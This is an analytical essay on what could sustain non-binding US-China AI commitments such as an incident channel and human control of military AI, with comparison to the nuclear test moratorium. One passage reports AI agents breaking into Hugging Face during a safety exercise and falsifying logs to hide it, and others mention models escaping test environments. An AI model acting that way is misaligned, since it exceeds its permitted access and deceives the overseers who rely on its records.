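# What can sustain US-China cooperation on AI governance without a binding treaty

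## How a promise without a treaty can hold

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and to open an incident channel, a direct line between the two governments for serious AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two months later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These agreements are not legally binding on either country.

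Governments keep some non-binding promises for decades and drop others soon after a new leader takes office. Four forces outside the talks might determine whether promises about AI last: public opinion, the interests of firms and scientists, pressure from other states, and treaties the two countries have already joined. Possibly none of them matters much, and each government will keep its word only as long as it benefits from doing so.

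### What binds, and who can undo it

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes treaties, executive agreements and political statements. In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the Senate approves it. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president makes it without the Senate's consent, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A political statement, which officials also call a political commitment or a non-binding instrument, creates no legal duty. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, a political statement in which 35 states made pledges on borders and human rights, still had real influence.

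Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is legally bound only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end even that obligation by making clear that it will not join. The George W. Bush administration did this in 2002, in a letter to the United Nations about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

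| Form | Who can end it in Washington | Who can end it in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | In practice the president, though members of Congress have contested this | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
| Signed but unratified treaty | The president, by declaring that the country will not join | The government, by the same declaration |
| Executive agreement, or its Chinese counterpart | The president, unless Congress or the Senate attached conditions | The body that approved it, often the State Council (the cabinet) |
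| Political statement | The president, at any time | The leadership, at any time |

The US Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. During the twentieth century, presidents began ending them on their own. When members of Congress sued in 1978 to stop President Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who holds that power. China's constitution explicitly gives the Standing Committee of its legislature the power to ratify and abrogate treaties and important agreements. The committee voted to ratify an extradition treaty with Hungary in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister* (2026). But the committee works under the leadership of the Communist Party, so its vote is a public step that the leadership has to take but is unlikely to be blocked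 by.

In both capitals, then, the same few people can usually withdraw from any of these commitments. Legal form changes how long the exit takes and what it looks like. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the Obama administration had treated as a binding executive agreement. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) explains that the agreement's terms did not let a party complete its exit before November 2020. The Obama administration considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political commitment. Trump announced the American exit from that deal on 8 May 2018, and no notice period delayed it.

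Telling a political statement from a binding agreement is not always simple. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, is working on this question. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional answer from the Commission's drafting committee, which rests on what the participants intended. A clause stating that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, though other provisions can contradict it. Without such a clause, one has to weigh all the signs together, and a label such as "memorandum of understanding" is not decisive.

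On that approach, the AI promises are political. The Chinese and American governments announced the September terms in separate documents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) sets these side by side, and they describe a dialogue in which the two sides will "exchange views". The November understanding on military AI is even less formal. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's official name for all AI).

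### How pressure could reach a leader

If public opinion helps hold a leader to an agreement, it does so through what political scientists call an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly breaking a promise or backing down. James Fearon gave the idea its modern form in 1994, writing about threats in military crises. For an audience cost to protect an agreement, the leader must have made the promise publicly, in words clear enough for people to recognise a breach. News of the breach must then reach them, and more of them must mind than approve. Voters who believe that China cheated first, or who never liked the deal, may instead reward a president for quitting. The leader must also foresee the public's reaction before deciding whether to break the promise.

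The second step depends partly on disclosure. Mulligan describes a US law, in force since September 2023, that requires the Secretary of State to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress every month and, with some exceptions, to publish them within 120 days. The law exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An understanding about military AI could well be exempt, and the public would then know only what officials chose to say about it.

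Xi does not face voters, and Chinese leaders partly control the channels through which public opinion reaches them. The Party decides which complaints may circulate, and censors can later remove criticism that officials had tolerated. Breaking a promise can still hurt leaders if they have encouraged the public to expect them to keep it, or if senior officials hold the broken promise against the person who made it. But the government has less reason to fear public pressure because it can reduce that pressure.

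Firms and scientists can help sustain an agreement when they form a domestic constituency, an organised group inside a country that gains from the agreement and can punish its government for leaving it. The agreement creates this constituency by giving people a sale, a research partnership or a rule they can plan around. The beneficiaries are few and each gains a lot, so they organise more easily than the general public. Ministers listen to them, and they can threaten to withhold money, investment or cooperation. Scientists usually have less money to withhold, but officials depend on them to judge whether a given restraint is harming the country.

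Companies can also use the same access for the opposite purpose. OpenAI has argued against some AI rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking). Any account of industry's influence therefore has to show which way industry pushed, not just that it had influence.

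Allies can help sustain the cooperation if they have something that Washington or Beijing wants, such as a military base, a vote at the United Nations, or help in enforcing export controls. They must threaten to withhold it if the promise is broken, and the threat has to be believable. That is hard for a country that relies on American protection, because refusing to help Washington may hurt it more than the end of a US-China dialogue would. China has few formal allies, and the nearest equivalent is the governments whose votes, markets or goodwill it is courting.

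Existing treaties can make it unlawful for a government to act against a non-binding promise. If a treaty in force covers some of the conduct the government promised to avoid, engaging in that conduct breaches the treaty even after the government drops the promise. Lawyers inside the government object, other parties to the treaty gain a right to respond, and states negotiating with it on unrelated subjects may trust it less. Non-binding promises can also acquire legal weight in other ways. Fife records the view of some members of his committee that such agreements can count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty. Some lawyers thought that a UN Security Council resolution had made parts of the Iran nuclear deal binding. But a legal duty would not necessarily have kept the US in the deal. As Mulligan pointed out at the time, US domestic law allowed the president and Congress to reimpose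 sanctions even if doing so violated international law.

### Cooperation that needs no outside help

A government may want to keep cooperating, though the discussion so far assumes it would otherwise leave. Cooperation is self-enforcing when each side continues because quitting would leave it worse off, even without outside pressure. For example, a government might answer calls on an incident channel because it wants its own calls answered.

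Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a version of this argument about the AI race as a whole. They reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that view, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of both racing from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophes such as a preventive war or an AI system that escapes human control. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal or sabotage the leader's models, so being first may not bring dominance. With these values, if one country holds back, the other gets 3 whether it races or not, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

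The result depends heavily on those two changes, and the paper asks readers to look only at the ranking of the outcomes. If its rival cooperates, a country scores 3 whether it cooperates or races, so any small extra gain from racing would bring the temptation back. A country that is sure its rival will race still scores higher by racing too, 1 against 0, though the paper leaves open whether it should. Outside pressure might be able to cancel a temptation as small as the one in the first case.

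In a simpler example with invented numbers, two governments have made a promise, and each side's gains and losses are measured against what it would have if both kept it. A government that quits while the other stays gains an advantage worth 3. It also loses 2 because future cooperation ends, and c because voters, firms, allies or treaty partners punish it. Its net gain is 3 − 2 − c, or 1 − c. The government left behind loses the same 2 in future cooperation and another 2 from its rival's head start. If both quit at once, the advantages cancel, each loses 2, and nobody outside punishes either for leaving a deal that the other has also left.

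| Payoffs (A, B) | B keeps the promise | B quits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 0, 0 | −4, 1 − c |
| A quits | 1 − c, −4 | −2, −2 |

With no outside pressure (c = 0), a government gains 1 by quitting, so the promise collapses. At c = 0.5, it still gains 0.5. Once c exceeds 1, quitting leaves it worse off, and each government does best by staying as long as it expects the other to stay. If a government is convinced that the other is about to leave, it will leave too, because −2 is better than −4, and no value of c in this example prevents that.

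The pressure also has to exist in both capitals, because an active American public and a well-organised American industry cannot sustain an agreement alone. Suppose c is 2 in Washington and 0.5 in Beijing. Beijing still gains by quitting, and Washington, seeing this, has a strong reason to quit first.

If the value of future cooperation rises from 2 to 4 and c returns to zero, quitting yields 3 − 4, a loss of 1, so the promise holds without outside pressure. There may still be petitions, worried chief executives and allied communiqués, and an observer could easily credit them with the promise's survival even though they did nothing to cause it.

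Secrecy affects this calculation more than anything else. A government that quits undetected keeps its advantage of 3, because the other side goes on cooperating and no audience objects. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from quitting is 3 − p(2 + c). When detection is certain, the pressure c must exceed 1 to deter quitting, as before. It must exceed 4 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 10 if the chance is one in four. If quitting cannot be detected at all, the gain is 3 however large c is.

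The AI promises differ in how easily outsiders can see a breach. Everyone can see whether a delegation turned up for a dialogue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that it remains unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what each side would share, so silence after an accident might or might not be a breach. Human involvement in military decisions happens inside command systems that each side hides from the other, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outside pressure therefore depends largely on verification, meaning ways of checking from outside whether a state is doing what it promised. Some of the outside forces can help with verification, for instance when an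 ally shares intelligence or an engineer talks to a reporter.

### The stress-point test

Moments when a government had a strong reason to break its promise offer better evidence for choosing among these explanations than the number of years the promise lasted. Duration cannot separate them, because a promise that nobody wanted to break would last under any of them. The test for each case is to find such a moment, then ask who pushed the government to keep its promise, how they did so, and whether it would have kept the promise anyway.

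The last part is the hardest to show, because nobody can rerun the decision without the outside pressure. Strong evidence includes a record of a leader who wanted to leave and cited the consequences of doing so, or a government that left soon after the pressure eased. The case for outside pressure is weaker if the government had little use for what it gave up, or if its main fear was that the other side would respond in kind. Cooperation based on that fear is self-enforcing, even when officials describe it as a public duty.

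The same test can be applied to the Iran deal, a promise that broke. In the spring of 2018, President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, had to decide whether to keep waiving sanctions. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany urged him to stay in. He left, so he must have expected to gain more by leaving than he would lose with those allies. Failures like this one have to be counted alongside the successes, because every kind of pressure would seem to work if we looked only at promises that survived.

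## The US-China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have opened an official dialogue on AI twice. The first produced one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. It lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The second came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. So far it has produced a promise to keep talking, a planned channel for communicating about incidents, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

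### One round in Geneva, one sentence in Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The White House said the talks should address "the risks of advanced AI systems". A later account from Fudan University in Shanghai emphasizes the dialogue mechanism itself and the formal contact it opened between the two governments in a new strategic field.

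The delegations sent to Geneva reflected the same difference. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies took part in supporting roles.

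The fullest descriptions of the meeting come from Americans. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that Washington sent leading technical experts to set out the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, so this is one side's version. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also describe a mismatch, with the conversation drifting into politics and trade. Geopolitechs suggests this happened because Beijing treated the AI dialogue as part of steadying the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing a security risk. If so, it made sense for Beijing to send diplomats.

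Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this point in their accounts of the meeting. As late as mid-2026, Asia Society described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the leaders negotiated only when and where to say that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this wise, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model, because he sees no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. In the two years since the Lima statement, there has been no public sign that either government wanted to hand a launch decision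 to a machine, so the commitment has apparently not been tested.

### Why the Geneva channel lapsed

The dialogue came under strain in January 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) recounts that Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office. In February the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and in June it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No second round of talks with China followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

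Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel failed mainly because it was run by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials, whose offices could not test advanced AI models and had no authority over how they were used. It calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that in both countries the people who can evaluate a model are usually not the people with power over it. Under those conditions, a president can endorse a dialogue, but no institution is equipped to continue the work.

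This can be true even if, as the American side recalls, Washington sent its best technical people. A delegate may understand the technology very well and still work in an office with no testing laboratory, no legal powers and a staff that leaves with the president. The State Department's post of special envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose acting holder co-led the American delegation, disappeared in the same transition.

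Still, the staffing argument probably explains less than Asia Society suggests. CAISI has more expertise in testing models than any other part of the US government, but that did not protect it from politics. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head after four days over previous work for the AI company Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A dialogue based there would have faced the same pressures. The new administration seems to have abandoned the Geneva talks mainly because it had rejected the policy they served, and thin staffing made that easier.

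Nobody seems to have pushed to continue the talks, either. None of these accounts mentions voters, companies or allies pressing Washington for a second round. After a single meeting, the talks had not yet given any group a benefit it would miss.

### The unofficial dialogues

Meetings outside government continued, including Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars, scientists and former officials talk without representing their governments. The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. China Focus reports that the dialogue began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Its most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, first published in August 2024 and updated in January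 2026.

Prominent researchers from both countries have met five times since October 2023 in a second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing session in March 2024, they agreed on five technical "red lines" for AI development, including autonomous self-replication and the use of AI to develop weapons. The contacts continued into March 2026, when researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American group that convenes the series, met scholars at Fudan University to compare how each country regulates advanced AI.

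China Focus gives several reasons why these talks survived. Private foundations pay for them, so government budget cuts cannot end them. Researchers in both countries face the same technical failures, and no established international body assesses AI risks for them as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Many participants also know each other from earlier jobs.

Another reason is that the participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so a new president had no promise to break and little cause to interfere. The Chinese participants are less separate from their government. China's AI safety research network includes agencies with direct government ties, so its participation suggests that Beijing at least tolerated the contact.

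The same distance from power limits what the meetings achieve. China Focus points out that there is no channel for bringing the glossary into the work of the US agency that sets technical standards, and that the think tanks that shape policy in Washington mostly work apart from the researchers who meet Chinese colleagues. Chinese participants are closer to officials, but their American counterparts cannot always tell whether they are hearing a scholar's judgement or a government's message. The essay proposes formal links with standards bodies and recruiting more Track 2 participants into government. Track 2 preserved a shared vocabulary and some friendships, but there is little sign that it led the governments to resume talks.

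### The second attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Trump visited Beijing five weeks later.

The two governments described the result of that visit differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Guo also said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His description was broader than Bessent's, which concerned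 terrorists and criminals. Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

Bessent led the preparations for the next step, and reports conflicted about whether the talks would happen. They took place on 20 September in New York, as part of trade negotiations with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. That brief session may explain why both governments already referred to a "next" meeting when they announced a few days later that they were establishing a dialogue.

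Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's readout, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology. The White House made the American announcement late on the Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its central sentence, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), sets up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The two sides were to hold the next exchange by November.

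Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches this almost clause for clause, including the incident channel and the November date, but it uses a different name for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence", and the foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in terms is not substantive, but one government announced a joint decision that the other ignored in its own announcement of the same summit. This is a reason for caution when only one of them reports an agreement.

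CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, immediately wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Bessent has since said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November the governments had still not said which incidents would be reportable, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

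Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. A similar break-in happened in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of Brookings would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything involving the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

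Triolo also pointed out that each government must first hear about incidents from its own companies. Both would need domestic reporting rules, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to judge which incidents meet it.

Whether a government would use such a channel depends on the kind of incident. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would notice, and Washington would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. Washington would need no outside pressure to make that call, because it would protect the US. But if a model escaped its test environment and the company caught it before anyone abroad was affected, reporting the escape would reveal information about the model and its developer's mistakes to a rival, while staying silent would have no downside. Such near misses may be the most useful incidents to share,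 but they are the ones governments are least likely to report. Triolo himself thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

### Who would do the work

The new talks have more political weight behind them than the Geneva talks did. Bessent has the president's authority to negotiate, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier. But there is still a gap between expertise and authority. The Treasury has little history with AI, and Bessent has a small staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let CAISI evaluate their models, but these arrangements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 created classified tests for advanced hacking ability, and it encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The National Security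 Agency has technical skill and much greater standing than CAISI, but an intelligence service would be an odd choice to represent the US in a first round of talks with China.

Responsibility for AI is just as scattered in China. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning agency, the security services and the armed forces all share it. Asia Society finds no institution with clear power to evaluate the risks of advanced models, and expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one or two years, with technical exchanges under political supervision.

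The misuse of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons is a promising early subject for talks because neither government wants that ability to spread. The US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a classified setting since April 2024. Cyber operations are a harder subject because each country suspects the other of conducting them.

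Putting AI under the trade negotiators also ties the AI talks to the trade truce. This helps the talks because both presidents want the truce, but the talks could suffer if it breaks down.

### Shenzhen, and the missing November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected Trump's coming visit to Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were to meet, to advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list those items. On 17 November, a day before the leaders' meeting opened, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI round.

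By early December, no public record showed that the round had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in person on 19 November, and the governments may count that conversation as the round, or officials may have met quietly alongside it. If neither is the case, the new dialogue missed its first deadline without public explanation. Outsiders have found it hard to confirm even a scheduled meeting, which is the easiest of the AI promises to check.

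The understanding on military decisions also came out of that visit, and the evidence for it is what Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times quotes two versions of what he said. In the first, the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Neither version defines "involved", which could include an officer approving a machine's target list in a few seconds.

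The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The statement does not mention the armed forces. Xi had used nearly the same phrase before the September summit, in a speech about AI in general, so his use of it in November is weak evidence of a new military promise.

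China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) observes that Beijing's readout also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. But Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that dealt with nuclear risks, among other things, and it did not mention military AI, although it would have been a suitable place to do so. After Lima, the two governments' statements on military AI had matched. After Shenzhen, Chinese readers have no official pledge on the subject to hold Xi to, and Americans have only Bessent's recollection.

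Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the missing detail matters because China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Unless governments define which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.

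The two presidents are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Analysts expect them to focus on extending the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, and to make little substantial progress. Neither government has announced that AI will be on the agenda. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that Beijing has learned to fulfil its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. He was describing the relationship in general, but an AI dialogue that moves in small steps would fit that approach.

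### What the talks should be for

In an article Brookings published in July, MacCarthy and Schonander call for specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. The talks would cover only hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models (which anyone can download and modify). MacCarthy and Schonander reject a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals.

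An exchange like that contains few promises to enforce, which should help it last, but the Geneva talks required no concessions either and lapsed after one round. The article also argued that Triolo's proposed crisis mechanism with red lines was unrealistic for the next phase. The red lines still do not exist, but within five months the governments had announced an incident channel and Bessent had reported a limit on military autonomy.

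McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also wants narrow talks but expects little from them alone. He thinks Beijing comes to AI dialogues looking for technology, and will accept real limits only once it believes that it cannot catch up and that Washington would detect cheating. He would combine the talks with much tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which he put at eight months, to at least eighteen. He opposes loosening the controls in the hope of goodwill, and he opposes waiting for a disaster to change minds, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did before Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963.

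Greater pressure could just as well persuade Beijing that the talks are a trap. In November, the United States issued new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and spoke about AI, so the talks can survive some pressure. But there is no evidence yet that pressure has made China more willing to accept limits, and McGuire himself thinks any agreement reached under present conditions would be impossible to verify.

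Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The paper called on both governments to discuss the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. It urged American officials to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, then ask whether China would consider ways to slow the most dangerous development. It argued that China has reason to be interested even without trust, because the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, a rogue AI could cause chaos across the country, and the Party probably thinks that such a system would come from an American company in a hurry.

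The think tank listed five results to aim for. The September summit produced the first, an emergency channel, at least on paper. It produced part of the third by setting a date for a further meeting, but it did not create a working group on slowing development. The governments did not define what counts as a genuine security threat from AI, commit to publishing research on how to control AI systems, or issue a joint presidential statement about loss of control. Bessent had dismissed a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank saw a possible opening in that remark, since a Chinese offer to pause would remove his stated reason, but it conceded that the American position might not change even then.

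China's official position is broader and less specific than any of these. China discusses the risks of AI together with its development, and presents the dialogue as part of managing the whole relationship. Chinese scholars tend to argue, as Xiao does, for practical cooperation alongside competition. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead.

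The most detailed Chinese terms appeared before the September talks in a post from the state broadcaster CCTV. Many observers read the post as a signal from the government, though it was not a government proposal. Its two conditions were that both sides separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States show, through investigations and outside audits, that any rules also bind its own companies. The post also raised joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which goes further than anything Washington has offered.

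The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because several states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from 2028. The first condition is harder to meet because Washington treats Chinese companies' copying of American models as a security problem, while Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Officials will have to draw some of that line anyway for the incident channel to work, since they cannot report serious incidents to each other until they agree on which ones are serious.

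## The halt to nuclear testing since the 1990s

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992, and China last declared a test in July 1996. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Until the treaty takes effect, each government relies on a declared moratorium that it can end on its own.

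These moratoriums have lasted about three decades, far longer than the AI talks. Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 known ones in the past thirty years, all by India, Pakistan or North Korea.

### How the testing stopped

People first turned against nuclear testing because of fallout, the radioactive dust scattered by above-ground blasts. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with more than twice the force its designers had expected, and the dust sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing that thousands of scientists had signed.

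The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Protest had helped to start the moratorium, but it gave nobody leverage over the Soviet government, which did not have to tolerate protesters at home.

Even this first halt had exceptions that outsiders could not easily see. American designers suspected that one of their warheads might produce a nuclear blast if its conventional explosives went off by accident. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, President Eisenhower approved a series of very small underground tests near Los Alamos to find out, and some released nuclear energy. The designers corrected the fault. The Soviet government learned of the tests and protested.

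In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Testing moved underground, where it spread much less fallout, and the protests faded. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten Hiroshima bombs). Each carried out about 300 more underground tests before that agreement took effect in 1990, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), an analysis for the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP.

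Local opposition mattered again at the end of the Cold War. In Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, a mass movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov campaigned against the Semipalatinsk test site, which closed in August 1991 after 456 tests. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a Soviet moratorium that October. With Soviet testing halted, the US Congress passed a law in 1992 that suspended American tests. After the suspension, the law allowed up to 15 more tests, none of which President Bill Clinton carried out, and it banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested.

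China kept testing, which gave Clinton a reason to resume American testing. China tested in October 1993, three months after he had extended the American moratorium. He ordered preparations for a possible test but extended the moratorium again in March 1994. China stopped only after finishing its own series on 29 July 1996. By then it had carried out 45 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States.

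### Why the halt outlived the Senate vote

The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Senators doubted that American warheads would stay safe and reliable without tests, or that anyone could catch China or Russia cheating. The ban on testing in American law had also weakened, because India and Pakistan's 1998 tests seem to have met the condition for lifting it. No president used this opening to resume testing, and both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration reaffirmed the moratorium in their reviews of nuclear policy. By comparison, the United States observed the limits on nuclear forces in SALT II, another treaty it never ratified, for only about seven years.

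A large part of the explanation is that the American weapons laboratories learned to maintain warheads without exploding them, through a programme called stockpile stewardship. It combines supercomputer simulations with X-ray and laser experiments and with subcritical tests, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has carried out 34 subcritical tests in Nevada since 1992. Rombach argues that an underground explosion mainly shows that a weapon works, whereas the newer methods show how and why.

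Supporters of testing reply that plutonium ages and that many of the simulations still depend on Cold War data. But the secretaries of energy and defence, who are in charge of the arsenal, have certified every year since 1996 that there is no scientific or military need for explosive tests (Rusten 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

The laboratories also gained from the halt. Stockpile stewardship receives between $10 billion and $16 billion a year, so scientists who might have lobbied for explosive tests have well-funded work that does not require them. This gives the halt a domestic constituency, though one could object that these scientists have a financial reason to keep certifying the programme. If they judged it inadequate, the government would resume underground tests.

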